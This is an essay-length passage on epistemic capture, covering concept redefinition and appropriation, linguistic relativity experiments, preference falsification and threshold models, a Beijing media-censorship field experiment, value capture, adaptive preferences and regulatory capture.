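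Both redefinitions kept a word of condemnation but took away much of its use. They did not stop people from thinking. The torture memos caused outrage when they leaked in June 2004 because the public still used "torture" in the ordinary way, and Vander Nat saw what the bill would do by reading it. Such a definition does the most harm to people whose complaints have to go through an official who applies it. If someone says she was tortured, most people will understand her, but the officials who could act on her complaint will not count what happened to her as torture. Critics of the consumer welfare standard in American competition law make a similar complaint about how it treats harm.

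### When a term spreads without its makers

An idea can also reach a wide public with its meaning intact and still do little for the people who produced it. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, divides this wrong into two parts. In epistemic detachment, a marginalised group's ideas enter general use, but the public stops associating them with that group. In epistemic misdirection, the benefits then go mainly to people who already had power.

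In July 1851 the *Westminster Review* published "The Enfranchisement of Women" under John Stuart Mill's name. Scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor Mill wrote it. Davis thinks the couple probably agreed to use his name because they doubted that the British public would listen to a woman on the subject. The essay likely gained readers and respect as a result, but later commentators treated her as a minor figure who had left little evidence of her abilities.

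Sojourner Truth, the abolitionist and campaigner for women's rights, had no such say. In 1863 Harriet Beecher Stowe published an article about her that put her words into an invented dialect and reported that she was dead, though she lived another twenty years. Stowe probably earned $200 for it, while Truth supported herself by selling her own life story at 25 cents a copy. Truth publicly corrected the article and told people to read her book.

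Davis calls this "conceptual theft" and distinguishes it from hermeneutical injustice, because the concepts exist and people use them. It also isn't always epistemic capture, since Taylor Mill's essay gave the public more arguments against the subjection of women even though she got no credit for them. Appropriation weakens criticism when the people who developed the ideas lose the standing to say what they meant, or to object when others misuse them. Truth kept enough of a following to answer Stowe. The women described in the prison memoir that became the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, another of Davis's examples, had much less chance to correct the script. The series' creator called the white, middle-class heroine her "Trojan Horse" for getting these women's stories past the networks. Davis grants that the tactic made the women more visible, but objects that the stories still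 revolve around the heroine.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò is more concerned with how a term's purpose can change. In development studies, "elite capture" describes better-off locals gaining control of aid intended for a whole community. Táíwò's book *Elite Capture* (2022) extends the phrase to political ideas, with "identity politics" as the main example. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, used that term in a 1977 statement to mean that Black women should work out their politics from their own situation. They combined this with socialism and a willingness to form alliances. As the term spread, people with more money, education and access used it for their own purposes. A company can now use the language of identity when appointing a new director, while leaving its cleaners' pay unchanged.

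This can happen without anyone planning it. People with advantages are more likely to be present when people decide how a movement's words will be used, and some of them belong to the group that coined the words. But every term changes as it spreads, and the people who coined it have no permanent right to decide its meaning. The Collective's statement is still available, so a reader can easily recover the older meaning. The newer use would count as epistemic capture only if it made it hard for someone who means what the Collective meant to be understood. That may well be true of "identity politics", though the history of the phrase does not prove it.

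### Repairing concepts, and what gets in the way

People who dislike how a word is now used can try to redefine it or replace it with a better one. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. The activists who chose the term "sexual harassment" were doing it, and so in a sense was Bybee. Philosophers usually assume that both sides in such a dispute want the best definition. Shields thinks this wrongly attributes philosophers' motives to lobbyists, and is perhaps too generous even to philosophers.

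Designing a concept is also easier than getting people to use it. Podosky (2021), in *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, argues that writers on the subject rely too much on individuals persuading one another, and describes two mechanisms that keep existing concepts in place. In psychological convergence, members of a community come to share stereotypes of the things a word applies to. In conceptual reproduction, people copy the way others have already used a term to classify things. For example, an official reproduces a concept when he files a complaint under "personal" because the last one was filed there, even if he has no view about the concept.

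Arguing over what the word means does not solve the problem, because the more powerful speaker tends to win and usually favours the existing usage. In one of Podosky's examples, a man imposes his own definition of "sexual harassment" on a woman. Although she has the term that the Ithaca activists fought for, he can still narrow it so that it excludes her complaint.

Copying is also how everyone learns to speak, so the survival of an old concept does not show that a dominant system is protecting it. The same habit hinders bad redefinitions such as Bybee's.

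Podosky opens with a dispute over the word "milk". In September 2019 the Nationals, a conservative Australian party, began lobbying to ban the word for drinks made from oats, soy or almonds. Dairy production had fallen to a 21-year low, and the lobbyists hoped that shoppers would buy more cow's milk if plant-based drinks could not be sold as milk. The animal rights group PETA wanted the word applied only to the plant-based kind. In Europe the Court of Justice has ruled that purely plant-based products cannot be sold as "milk", "butter" or "cheese". The ruling restricts what producers may print on the carton, but shoppers can still ask for oat milk.

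## How far language limits what people can think

In planning Newspeak, the Party assumes that people cannot think what they have no words for. The best-known defender of something like this view was Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American fire-prevention engineer who studied Native American languages. "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," he wrote, and he thought nobody could talk at all without accepting their language's categories.

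His readers have drawn two theses from this. The strong thesis, linguistic determinism, is that a person's language fixes what they can think, so they can't have a thought they have no word for. The weak thesis, linguistic relativity, is only that differences between languages cause some differences in thinking. A word may make a thought quicker to reach, easier to remember or easier to share, but people can have the thought without it. If determinism is true, anyone who controls a vocabulary can make a criticism unthinkable by removing a word, whereas if only relativity is true, they can just make the criticism harder to reach, remember or share.

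Whorf traced his idea that language shapes thought to his job, where a worker had caused an explosion by tossing a cigarette into a petrol drum that people called "empty", though it was full of vapour. Steven Pinker replies in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that petrol vapour is invisible, so the man's eyes probably misled him, not the English language. Even on Whorf's version, the label may have drawn the man's attention away from the danger, but he would still have understood a warning about vapour.

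Whorf's linguistic evidence was weaker still. He translated an Apache sentence about a dripping spring as "As water, or springs, whiteness moves downward" and concluded that Apaches think quite unlike English speakers. The psycholinguists Eric Lenneberg and Roger Brown objected that he had studied Apache grammar without studying any Apache people. Pinker adds that "He walks", translated the same way, becomes "As solitary masculinity, leggedness proceeds." Whorf also claimed that Hopi had no words or grammatical forms referring directly to time. The anthropologist Ekkehart Malotki later documented Hopi tenses, words for days, weeks, months and seasons, and a calendar based on the sun's position on the horizon.

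Claims that a language lacks some word need checking. According to earlier accounts, Awetý, an Amazonian language, had only five or ten counting terms, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared system of twenty.

A later experiment seemed to show that a language could handicap criticism, but Pinker reports that the difference it found between American and Chinese students disappeared when other psychologists corrected faults in its stories. Marcuse thought that criticism compares what exists with what could exist. English has a grammatical form for this ("if he had read Chinese, he would have discovered..."), and Alfred Bloom believed that Chinese had no simple equivalent. He gave the students a story about a European philosopher who could not read Chinese, which listed what would have followed if he could,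 and asked which of these things had happened. The Americans correctly answered "none" 98 per cent of the time, and the Chinese students 7 per cent. The psychologists Terry Au, Yohtaro Takano and Lisa Liu then found that Bloom had written his stories in stilted Chinese and that some of them were ambiguous.

### Exact quantities without number words

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, offer a better test of the strong thesis. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked Pirahã adults to describe piles of thread spools. Those who saw a pile grow from one spool to ten used *hói* only for a single spool, as if it meant "one". But others, who saw a pile shrink from ten, used it for as many as six. The researchers concluded that the word means something like "few" or "fewer", and that Pirahã has no way to express any exact quantity, even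 one.

Before asking for these descriptions, they had tested how well fourteen adults, most of those in one village, could match quantities. An experimenter set out some spools, and the participant had to lay down the same number of balloons in a line. Nine of the fourteen also did the last task in the table.

| Task | What happened to the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Stood in an even line that the balloons could match | 54 of 56 |
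| Uneven | Stood in a line, in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | Stood in a line stretching away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | Stood in a line, then went behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| "Nuts in a can" | Dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã can recognise exact quantities even though they have no words for them. When they could pair each balloon with a spool, they almost always matched the number correctly, whereas people with no idea of exact quantity would be expected to accept seven balloons as a match for eight spools. They made mistakes when they could no longer pair the objects and had to keep track of the quantity across time or space. Frank and colleagues therefore call number words a "cognitive technology", a tool for remembering and communicating quantities that people can already recognise.

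Peter Gordon had earlier found that Pirahã speakers made mistakes even in one-to-one matching, which gave linguistic determinism some of its strongest support. But many of his tasks had data from only four men, and he used AA batteries on an uneven surface, where Frank and colleagues suspect they rolled about. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three Pirahã studies, still gives words a larger role, treating them as fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three.

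*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) describes mixed evidence from other peoples. Children in Australia's Northern Territory whose languages lack words for high exact numbers did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They used spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children relied on language. Among the Tsimane', another Amazonian people, how high people could count aloud limited how well they matched quantities. People without number words can sometimes, but not always, use another method.

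These findings may not carry over to political ideas. A Pirahã man can check his answer by looking at the table, but nobody can tell that two bosses are committing the same wrong just by looking at them. The finding about memory is easier to apply, since the women in Ithaca also needed a general term before they could count their separate experiences together.

### Russian blues

English speakers can call any shade of blue "blue", but Russian speakers have to call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker blues *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, asked speakers of both languages to tell shades of blue apart as fast as they could. The Russian speakers were faster when the two shades fell on opposite sides of the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy* than when both had the same name. English speakers showed no such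 advantage.

The Russian speakers' advantage might come from vision trained by years of sorting blues, or from silently naming the colours during the task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* sets out how a second task can separate these explanations. Someone who is busy with words cannot easily use them to help with colours, but trained vision should work regardless. Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See* reports that the advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers did a verbal task at the same time, but remained when they did a spatial one. This suggests that they were silently naming the colours, and that Russian had not permanently changed how they saw blue. English speakers could also tell the shades apart.

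Even this modest effect is in doubt. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the original tasks and found no gain in speed at the boundary between the two blues, although Russian speakers did show one at the boundary between light blue and green. A computer simulation, *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026), has since shown how such an effect could arise, but it cannot settle whether people show it. The network modelled on Russian separated shades of blue more sharply than the one modelled on English, while the two treated greens almost identically.

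Language also has unusually little room to influence how people think about colour, because human eyes already divide the spectrum. Pinker cites Eleanor Rosch's work with the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has only two colour words. The Dani learned a new colour category faster when it centred on a typical bright red than on an off-red, so they were responding to a difference they had no word for. Social categories have no comparable basis in eyesight, so words could matter more there.

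### The beast and the virus

Most words in political argument frame an issue, making some considerations more prominent, without creating or removing ideas. In the best-known experiment on metaphor, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then said what Addison should do.

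Students who read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, in 74 per cent of their proposals. Students who read about a virus did so in 56 per cent of theirs, and the rest of their proposals favoured social reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent of the students chose the metaphor, while most chose the statistics.

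In a further experiment, changing a single word in the opening sentence, from "beast" to "virus", still produced a gap of 71 to 54 per cent. People showed no such gap when they only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked people which of four issues they would investigate before giving advice. Forty per cent of the beast group chose policing or punishment, against 22 per cent of the virus group. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, perhaps because readers had already made sense of the facts without it.

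These effects don't show that people lost the ability to think of an option, since more than half of the virus group still wanted enforcement and a quarter of the beast group still thought of reform. Listing the options may have mattered more than the metaphor did. Only about 30 per cent of people chose enforcement from a list of four issues, whereas about 62 per cent had proposed it when they had to come up with their own ideas. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that people often leave out reform because it doesn't come to mind, and will consider it once someone mentions it.

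In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that describing crime as a beast or a virus also affected people who chose from a list of policies, including those who could not remember which metaphor they had read. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tested this claim in four experiments. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", because the earlier studies had compared the two metaphors only with each other. They also wrote a version without phrases like "defense systems have weakened". Such phrases fit both metaphors and could have reinforced either.

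They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the experiments. The first three, with 253, 259 and 252 people, were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. Each person ranked five policies, and her score was the number of enforcement policies, rather than reforms, in her top two. The average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version. The beast group was also no more likely than the virus group to rank an enforcement policy first (53 per cent did, compared with 55 per cent).

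In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. They may just have been responding to what they had learned, rather than showing a bias, because the earlier question was about crime in large cities generally and the later one was about a city where crime had risen sharply.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted, which changes the answers researchers should expect, and that the metaphors still had some influence. Steen and colleagues used ranked lists, so their results do not directly contradict the original finding, which was about proposals people think up for themselves. But an effect that depends this much on the wording, the year and the form of the question is probably small.

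All these studies tested a single reading of a short text, so they cannot show what happens when people hear a metaphor every day for twenty years. The effect might be larger, particularly if the metaphor steers people towards information that confirms it, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest. It might also be smaller, because people hear other metaphors and notice when one doesn't fit.

### Davidson on untranslatable minds

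In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) thought the strong thesis could be rejected without experiments. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which people supposedly organise experience. Davidson rejected the idea that two peoples could have schemes so different that neither could express the other's thoughts. He noticed that Whorf, who said that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", had used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

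Davidson links schemes to languages. Speakers can share a scheme if their languages can be translated, so a completely alien scheme would need a language that was largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson argues that nobody can make sense of this combination, and he draws on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for any theory of truth for a language. For each sentence in the language, the theory must say that the sentence is true if and only if a certain condition holds, and it must state that condition by translating the sentence into the theorist's own language. Davidson thinks this test captures how people understand truth, and that they have no grasp of truth apart from translation.

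Partial failure of translation is more relevant to capture. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, so he may have mistaken one for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely using "yawl" in an unusual way. To decide which, the listener has to assume that they agree about most other things, such as that there is a boat in front of them. Davidson calls this assumption charity and says it isn't optional, because without it an interpreter could not begin to work out what anyone means. Misunderstandings make sense only when people already understand each other about most things, so nobody could ever have grounds for judging that other people's concepts were radically different from their own.

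If Davidson is right, a critic cannot coherently claim that captured people live in a separate mental world. To say what they fail to see, she has to understand most of what they say, so she should be able to explain the missing idea in words they mostly share. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) replies that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative conceptual schemes. But most claims of capture concern a local gap, such as a missing word for one kind of mistreatment, and Davidson allows for those, writing that "what comes easily in one language may come hard in another."

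Even when translation is possible, people may not attempt it. Understanding someone requires interpreting them charitably, but an official can decline to try. Kate Harps and the Cornell ombudsman spoke the same language, but he still treated her complaint as a matter of professional manners.

Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that replacing words replaces thoughts. He imagines himself as "Minister of Scientific Language", ordering people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions and intentions. The minister could not tell from the new vocabulary whether he had succeeded, since people might use the new phrases to mean what they had meant by the old ones. Similarly, a Post Office employee could use the word "exception" to mean a bug.

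### Pinker's case against Newspeak

Pinker applies a similar argument to Orwell. He predicts that in 2050 people would still be able to think about freedom and equality without names for them, because he believes thought happens in "mentalese", an inner code with its own symbols for concepts, rather than in English or any other spoken language. People often say something and realise that it isn't what they meant, so they must have meant something before they found the words. One word can also stand for several thoughts, as in the newspaper headline "Iraqi Head Seeks Arms", whose writer presumably had only one meaning in mind.

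He also predicts that Newspeak words would soon pick up new meanings, perhaps including the banned ones, because there are far more concepts than words and listeners constantly fill in what speakers leave out. Finally, he expects children to defeat the Party by turning Newspeak into a full natural language, possibly within a generation, because children build a complex grammar that goes beyond the language they hear.

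Some evidence for thought without language comes from Ildefonso, a 27-year-old Mexican immigrant in Los Angeles who had grown up without speech, writing or sign language. When Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, began to teach him, he learned written addition in three minutes. He later told her that as a child he had begged his parents to send him to school. He seems to have wanted to go, and minded not going, long before he could say so, although he described this only after he had learned to sign. Pinker also reports that other adults without language could repair broken locks and handle money.

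*Pinker on the thinker* objects that this is poor evidence for mentalese. Repairing a lock may take only visual imagination, and spiders build intricate structures without anyone crediting them with a mental language. The objection has force for political ideas. A person can want to go to school without believing that every child has a right to go, and Ildefonso's history does not show that someone could reach the second idea without language.

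The prediction about children is also incomplete. Their inventiveness with grammar would let them build complicated sentences, but they would not learn from it that people had once demanded equality before the law, or why. They would have to work that out again from their own experience. They might well do so, since the women in Ithaca worked out a new concept from theirs. But the women needed a classroom, several activists and a public meeting, and the Party would have arrested everyone involved.

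Pinker treats government euphemisms as lies, which stop working once someone points them out. This is largely true of "revenue enhancement" for taxes, but it depends on someone being willing to point out the euphemism and an audience being willing to listen. Orwell's rebel could call Big Brother "ungood" in Newspeak but couldn't argue for the claim, and having an inner language separate from speech would not help much with making that argument.

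### Memory, attention and other people

The case against the strong thesis also defeats the strongest claim of capture, that a dominant system can make criticism impossible just by removing or redefining words. People can recognise differences they have no name for, use old words in new ways and coin words when they need them. The claim that such changes make criticism harder needs only the weak thesis. The Pirahã results support that thesis best, because they show that people without a word for something can lose track of it even when they understand it. The evidence that words direct attention is less secure, because the findings on Russian blues and crime metaphors are disputed. None of these experiments tests whether losing words makes criticism rare.

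These studies also provide little evidence about coordination, because nearly all of them tested people one at a time. A complaint usually has to pass between people who were not there when the event happened. A Pirahã speaker can match eight spools laid out in front of her, but she has no word for exactly eight if she wants to ask someone in another village for that many balloons. She could send eight spools to show how many she wants, but a worker who wants to tell strangers about an unfair boss has no similarly simple object to send.

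## When people could criticise but have reason not to

A worker may know what is wrong with her boss, have a word for it and have colleagues who would understand, yet say nothing because she needs the job. A regulator who hopes to work one day for the industry she regulates has a similar reason to hold back. Someone else may say nothing because the matter has never interested her. An observer could mistake any of them for someone who lacks the concepts needed to criticise.

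People who don't criticise a system need different kinds of help, depending on why they don't. A new concept could help someone who cannot make sense of her experience, but a frightened worker needs protection, and someone who isn't interested needs a reason to pay attention. A postmaster who pleaded guilty to avoid prison may still have thought the computer was wrong.

### Preference falsification

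The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when social pressure leads people to publicly state views they do not privately hold. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference as the one she conveys to other people.

In the simplest version of Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Let *x*, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how far she privately favours the opposition, and let *S* be the share of public support she expects the opposition to have. Her two options are worth:

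- Supporting the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- Supporting the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

The terms *f* and *F* stand for what she gains from being known as a supporter of each side, such as company, protection and a sense of importance. Each grows as its side grows. *N* is the satisfaction of saying what she believes. She joins the opposition when the sum for that side is larger. Neither sum includes her effect on who governs, because one person's stance has almost no effect on that. *N* explains why a falling ruler's most sincere supporters leave last. Some of the Shah of Iran's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had lost power.

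Each critic who keeps quiet makes *S* smaller. The next critic then has less company if she speaks and more to gain by siding with the government, so people who privately agree make it harder for one another to say so. They may also misjudge *S*, like the woman in Ithaca who thought she was alone.

### Ten people with ten thresholds

Suppose ten employees all believe that their firm's accounts are false. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before she will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The employee with threshold 0 speaks first, and the employee with threshold 1 follows. Two people have now spoken, so the employee with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all ten have spoken.

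If one employee becomes slightly more cautious and her threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still speaks, but the other nine stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten still believe that the accounts are false.

This is a smaller version of an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which has a crowd of 100 potential rioters. Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report the different outcomes of two almost identical crowds. They would report that a crowd of radicals had rioted in one city, and that a "demented troublemaker" had broken a window in front of solid citizens in the other. A visitor to the quieter office would make the same mistake and see one crank among nine contented colleagues.

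A group may stay silent even when its members feel more strongly. If all ten employees had a threshold of 1, they would on average be much more willing to speak than the original ten, but each would wait for somebody else to start.

These results depend on people sticking rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people usually followed their thresholds but occasionally acted too early or too late. A little of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability, and its effects were greater in larger groups. Someone who speaks before their threshold is reached can fill the gap left by a missing critic. A single gap is therefore a poor explanation for years of silence among thousands of people. More likely, nearly all of them have something to lose by speaking, or few of them have a complaint.

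### From silence to forgetting

Silence can also cause ideas to be lost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains how in his New Republic review of Kuran's later book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Holding a view that everybody else calls stupid or offensive is unpleasant, so some dissenters eventually give it up. Others keep it to themselves, and their children never hear it. An idea that was "unthinkable", meaning that decent people did not express it, may end up "unthought". Someone who has never heard that girls should have the same education as boys may not think of it herself.

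When a dominant system's pressure leaves a younger generation without a concept that the older one had, it has caused epistemic capture in the fullest sense. But this process can be slow. By 1989, communist governments had ruled Eastern Europe for about forty years, and many people there still knew what they wanted to say against them.

Sunstein objects to Kuran's treating private views as the genuine ones. People form their private views under social influence too, and may not endorse them on reflection. If a racist is ashamed of his racism, the tolerant opinions he voices in public may be closer to what he thinks is right. Pressure against defending Hitler also causes some preference falsification, which few people regret. So evidence that people are hiding a view does not show that the view is sound, or that they would be better off without the pressure to hide it.

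### Free access to uncensored news

People may hold back from criticism out of fear, but also because they think there is nothing worth finding out. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this second reason with university students in Beijing, where the Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites. They published the study as *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019), but the figures here come from a longer draft (Chen and Yang, 2018).

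In November 2015 researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to get round the censorship and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. The first, of 313 students, received the software free for 18 months. Another 650 received the software and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received the encouragement without the software, to check whether encouragement alone changed opinions. The remaining 185 received neither.

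Access alone did very little. Only 55 per cent of the students who were simply given the software activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. Students with access alone spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters, which told students about blocked news sites and how these often reported sensitive events differently. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, with the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software now read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week.

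People in the encouraged group kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across the whole group, including those who never activated the software. That is not much, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

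At the end of the study, the encouraged students with access answered about 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven on censored news, than students without such exposure. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They were more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. Students who received encouragement without the software hardly differed from those who received neither, so the reading itself probably caused these differences.

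Some of the new criticism was inaccurate. The encouraged students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, but it ended at 3,307.

These students had not lost the ability to criticise their government, since a few minutes of news a week made them more critical. Chen and Yang also doubt that fear held them back, because such small payments would probably not have overcome serious fear. They add that 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used the software to look at pornography at least once, despite knowing that it logged their activity. This is weaker evidence, as a student might worry much more about a record of his political reading. The most likely explanation is that the students underestimated the value of foreign news. Nearly all knew that censorship existed, but many did not expect to learn much by getting round it.

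Students had to read the news for a while before they valued it. The newsletters that showed them where to look failed, although Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look".

Whether this counts as capture depends on why the students had undervalued uncensored news. Chen and Yang conclude that the regime fosters an environment in which people don't ask for sensitive information. But the experiment randomly assigned access and encouragement, not the years of censorship and propaganda that came before, so it shows that interest could rise but not how far the government had lowered it. Students in an uncensored country might ignore foreign newspapers too, and Chen and Yang suggest that temporary encouragement could have a lasting effect there as well. Comparing the two groups would help separate the government's influence from ordinary indifference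 to news.

### Value capture

An institution can also change what people want. One way is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which an institution's simplified measure replaces a person's own rich values. Nguyen (2024) sets three conditions for this in *Value Capture*: the person has rich or still-developing values, something in her surroundings offers an explicit and usually simpler version of them, and she lets that version dominate her reasoning without adapting it.

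Nguyen's main case comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking them, the schools had different purposes. Some concentrated on academic research or corporate law, and others on helping poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and talked to people, and often had to ask themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

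The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that focused on serving its neighbourhood therefore tended to slip down the list, and its donations and applications fell sharply. Most schools gave up their distinctive purposes and concentrated on the ranking.

The administrators may have disliked chasing the ranking. Someone who does so to keep her school open can still explain what is wrong with the ranking, and her problem is her incentives. According to Espeland and Sauder, most applicants came to care about the ranking itself, assuming that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the list showed which one it was. If a critic told such an applicant that a school had closed its free clinic for tenants, he would understand but might see no loss if the school had also risen four places.

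People can even keep their old values in name. Nguyen describes academics who say they care about truth and wisdom but judge their own work by how often others cite it. They could state a standard that counts against the way they work, but they no longer apply it.

People can use a measure without being captured by it. A student who wants to reform immigration law may look for a well-ranked school because it will give her influence, and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better. This makes value capture hard to identify from behaviour. Employers care about rankings, so an applicant who picks the highest-ranked school may just want a job. Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions, whose participants may be unusually interested in rankings.

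A stronger case is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the list. A higher place brought no concrete reward, but the prestige may have been enough to motivate them.

Value capture is often voluntary, as when people buy step counters because they want the motivation, and Nguyen does not think it is always bad. It becomes epistemic capture only when the measure makes people unable to recognise a fault in the system that supplied it, or to understand someone else's complaint about that system.

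### Adaptive preferences

People may also stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it adjusts to the available options without the person intending it, and he distinguished this from a deliberate effort to be content with what one has.

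In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had shown no anger about their conditions before a government programme encouraged them to think about them. Afterwards they demanded water and electricity from local officials. These women had not known that life could be otherwise, whereas the fox talked itself out of something it had once wanted.

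Calling a preference adaptive can be disrespectful, because it lets an outsider set aside what someone says about her own life. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, objects that people often dismiss disabled people's reports of living well on these grounds. Uma Narayan makes a related point about women in a Muslim community in Delhi who wore the veil. They complained that it was uncomfortable and limited their education, but they also valued the respectability it gave them. An observer who assumed they had simply absorbed their community's ideas would have missed both the complaint and the reasoning.

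Nussbaum does not discount a preference merely because circumstances shaped it. She judges circumstances by a list of things everyone should be able to have, such as health and bodily safety, and would leave people free to turn down anything on it. This protects people from being forced to live differently, but she may still conclude that they are wrong about their own good.

The women in Andhra Pradesh are an easier case, because they later criticised their conditions themselves. The programme had influenced them, as the quizzes had influenced the students in Beijing, and people who change their minds under a new influence don't always change them for the better. But the women wanted clean water, and anyone could check whether theirs was dirty. The label is much harder to justify when people know the alternatives, can explain their choice and still prefer what they have.

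### Finding out what people hide

Secret ballots are the most direct way to detect preference falsification, because they remove most of the risk of answering honestly. In June 1989, Polish voters gave candidates backed by the Solidarity trade union 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. But people can only use a ballot to answer the question on it, so postmasters voting in secret on a pay offer could not have recorded doubts about Horizon.

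A list experiment gives survey respondents similar cover. Chen and Yang ran one before handing out any software. They showed half of the students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. The other half got the same question with a fifth statement added, "I completely trust the central government of China". If the first half had agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, the difference would imply that about 30 per cent agreed with the fifth, without revealing which students did.

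By this method, 69.7 per cent of the students did not completely trust the government. When the researchers put the statement directly to the students who had seen only four statements, 68.9 per cent rejected it. The two figures are so close that few students can have been hiding this opinion. But the opinion is mild, and a student who admits to it might still conceal a wish for a different system of government. A list experiment also cannot detect a criticism that nobody has thought of.

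Sudden revolutions provide evidence on a larger scale. In September 1977, the CIA considered the Shah's position very secure, but he left Iran 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978, his aides were still looking for a new place of exile for him because his permission to stay in France expired the following April. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran gave the same explanation for the revolutions in Eastern Europe. He argued that people had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising, and that opposition grew explosively once enough of them lost their fear.

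If millions of people start to criticise a government within a few weeks of its becoming safer to do so, most of them probably had the necessary ideas already. But Kuran accepts that some may have acquired their complaints along the way, because seeing others turn against a government can alert contented people to its failings. People may also have been moved by hope of success rather than by lower risk, and Kuran's equations don't include that hope. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp reports that, judging by surveys from 1990, East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. These surveys may be unreliable, though, because people who have just seen a government fall may remember having been more confident than they were.

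A revolution also gives people new reasons to hide what they think. A year after the change of regime in Hungary, one Hungarian said that "you can't find a Communist anywhere". Some people who had called themselves Communists had presumably never believed in communism, and others had learned to keep quiet about their belief.

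## How regulators and experts adopt an industry's terms

Bank regulators are supposed to notice what is wrong with banks, which becomes difficult if they see banking as bankers do. Unlike the people in Kuran's model, such regulators may be saying what they really think. Economists and lawyers have long tried to explain why regulators favour the industries they oversee, and their explanations have shifted from financial motives towards the way regulators see the industry.

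In Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation, a few large companies each have a lot to gain from a rule and can easily work together, while millions of customers each have too little at stake to organise. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels of influence besides bribery. An agency may depend on the companies it regulates for its funds, companies may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. An official influenced in these ways may still recognise that a rule is bad for the public but have reasons not to criticise it.

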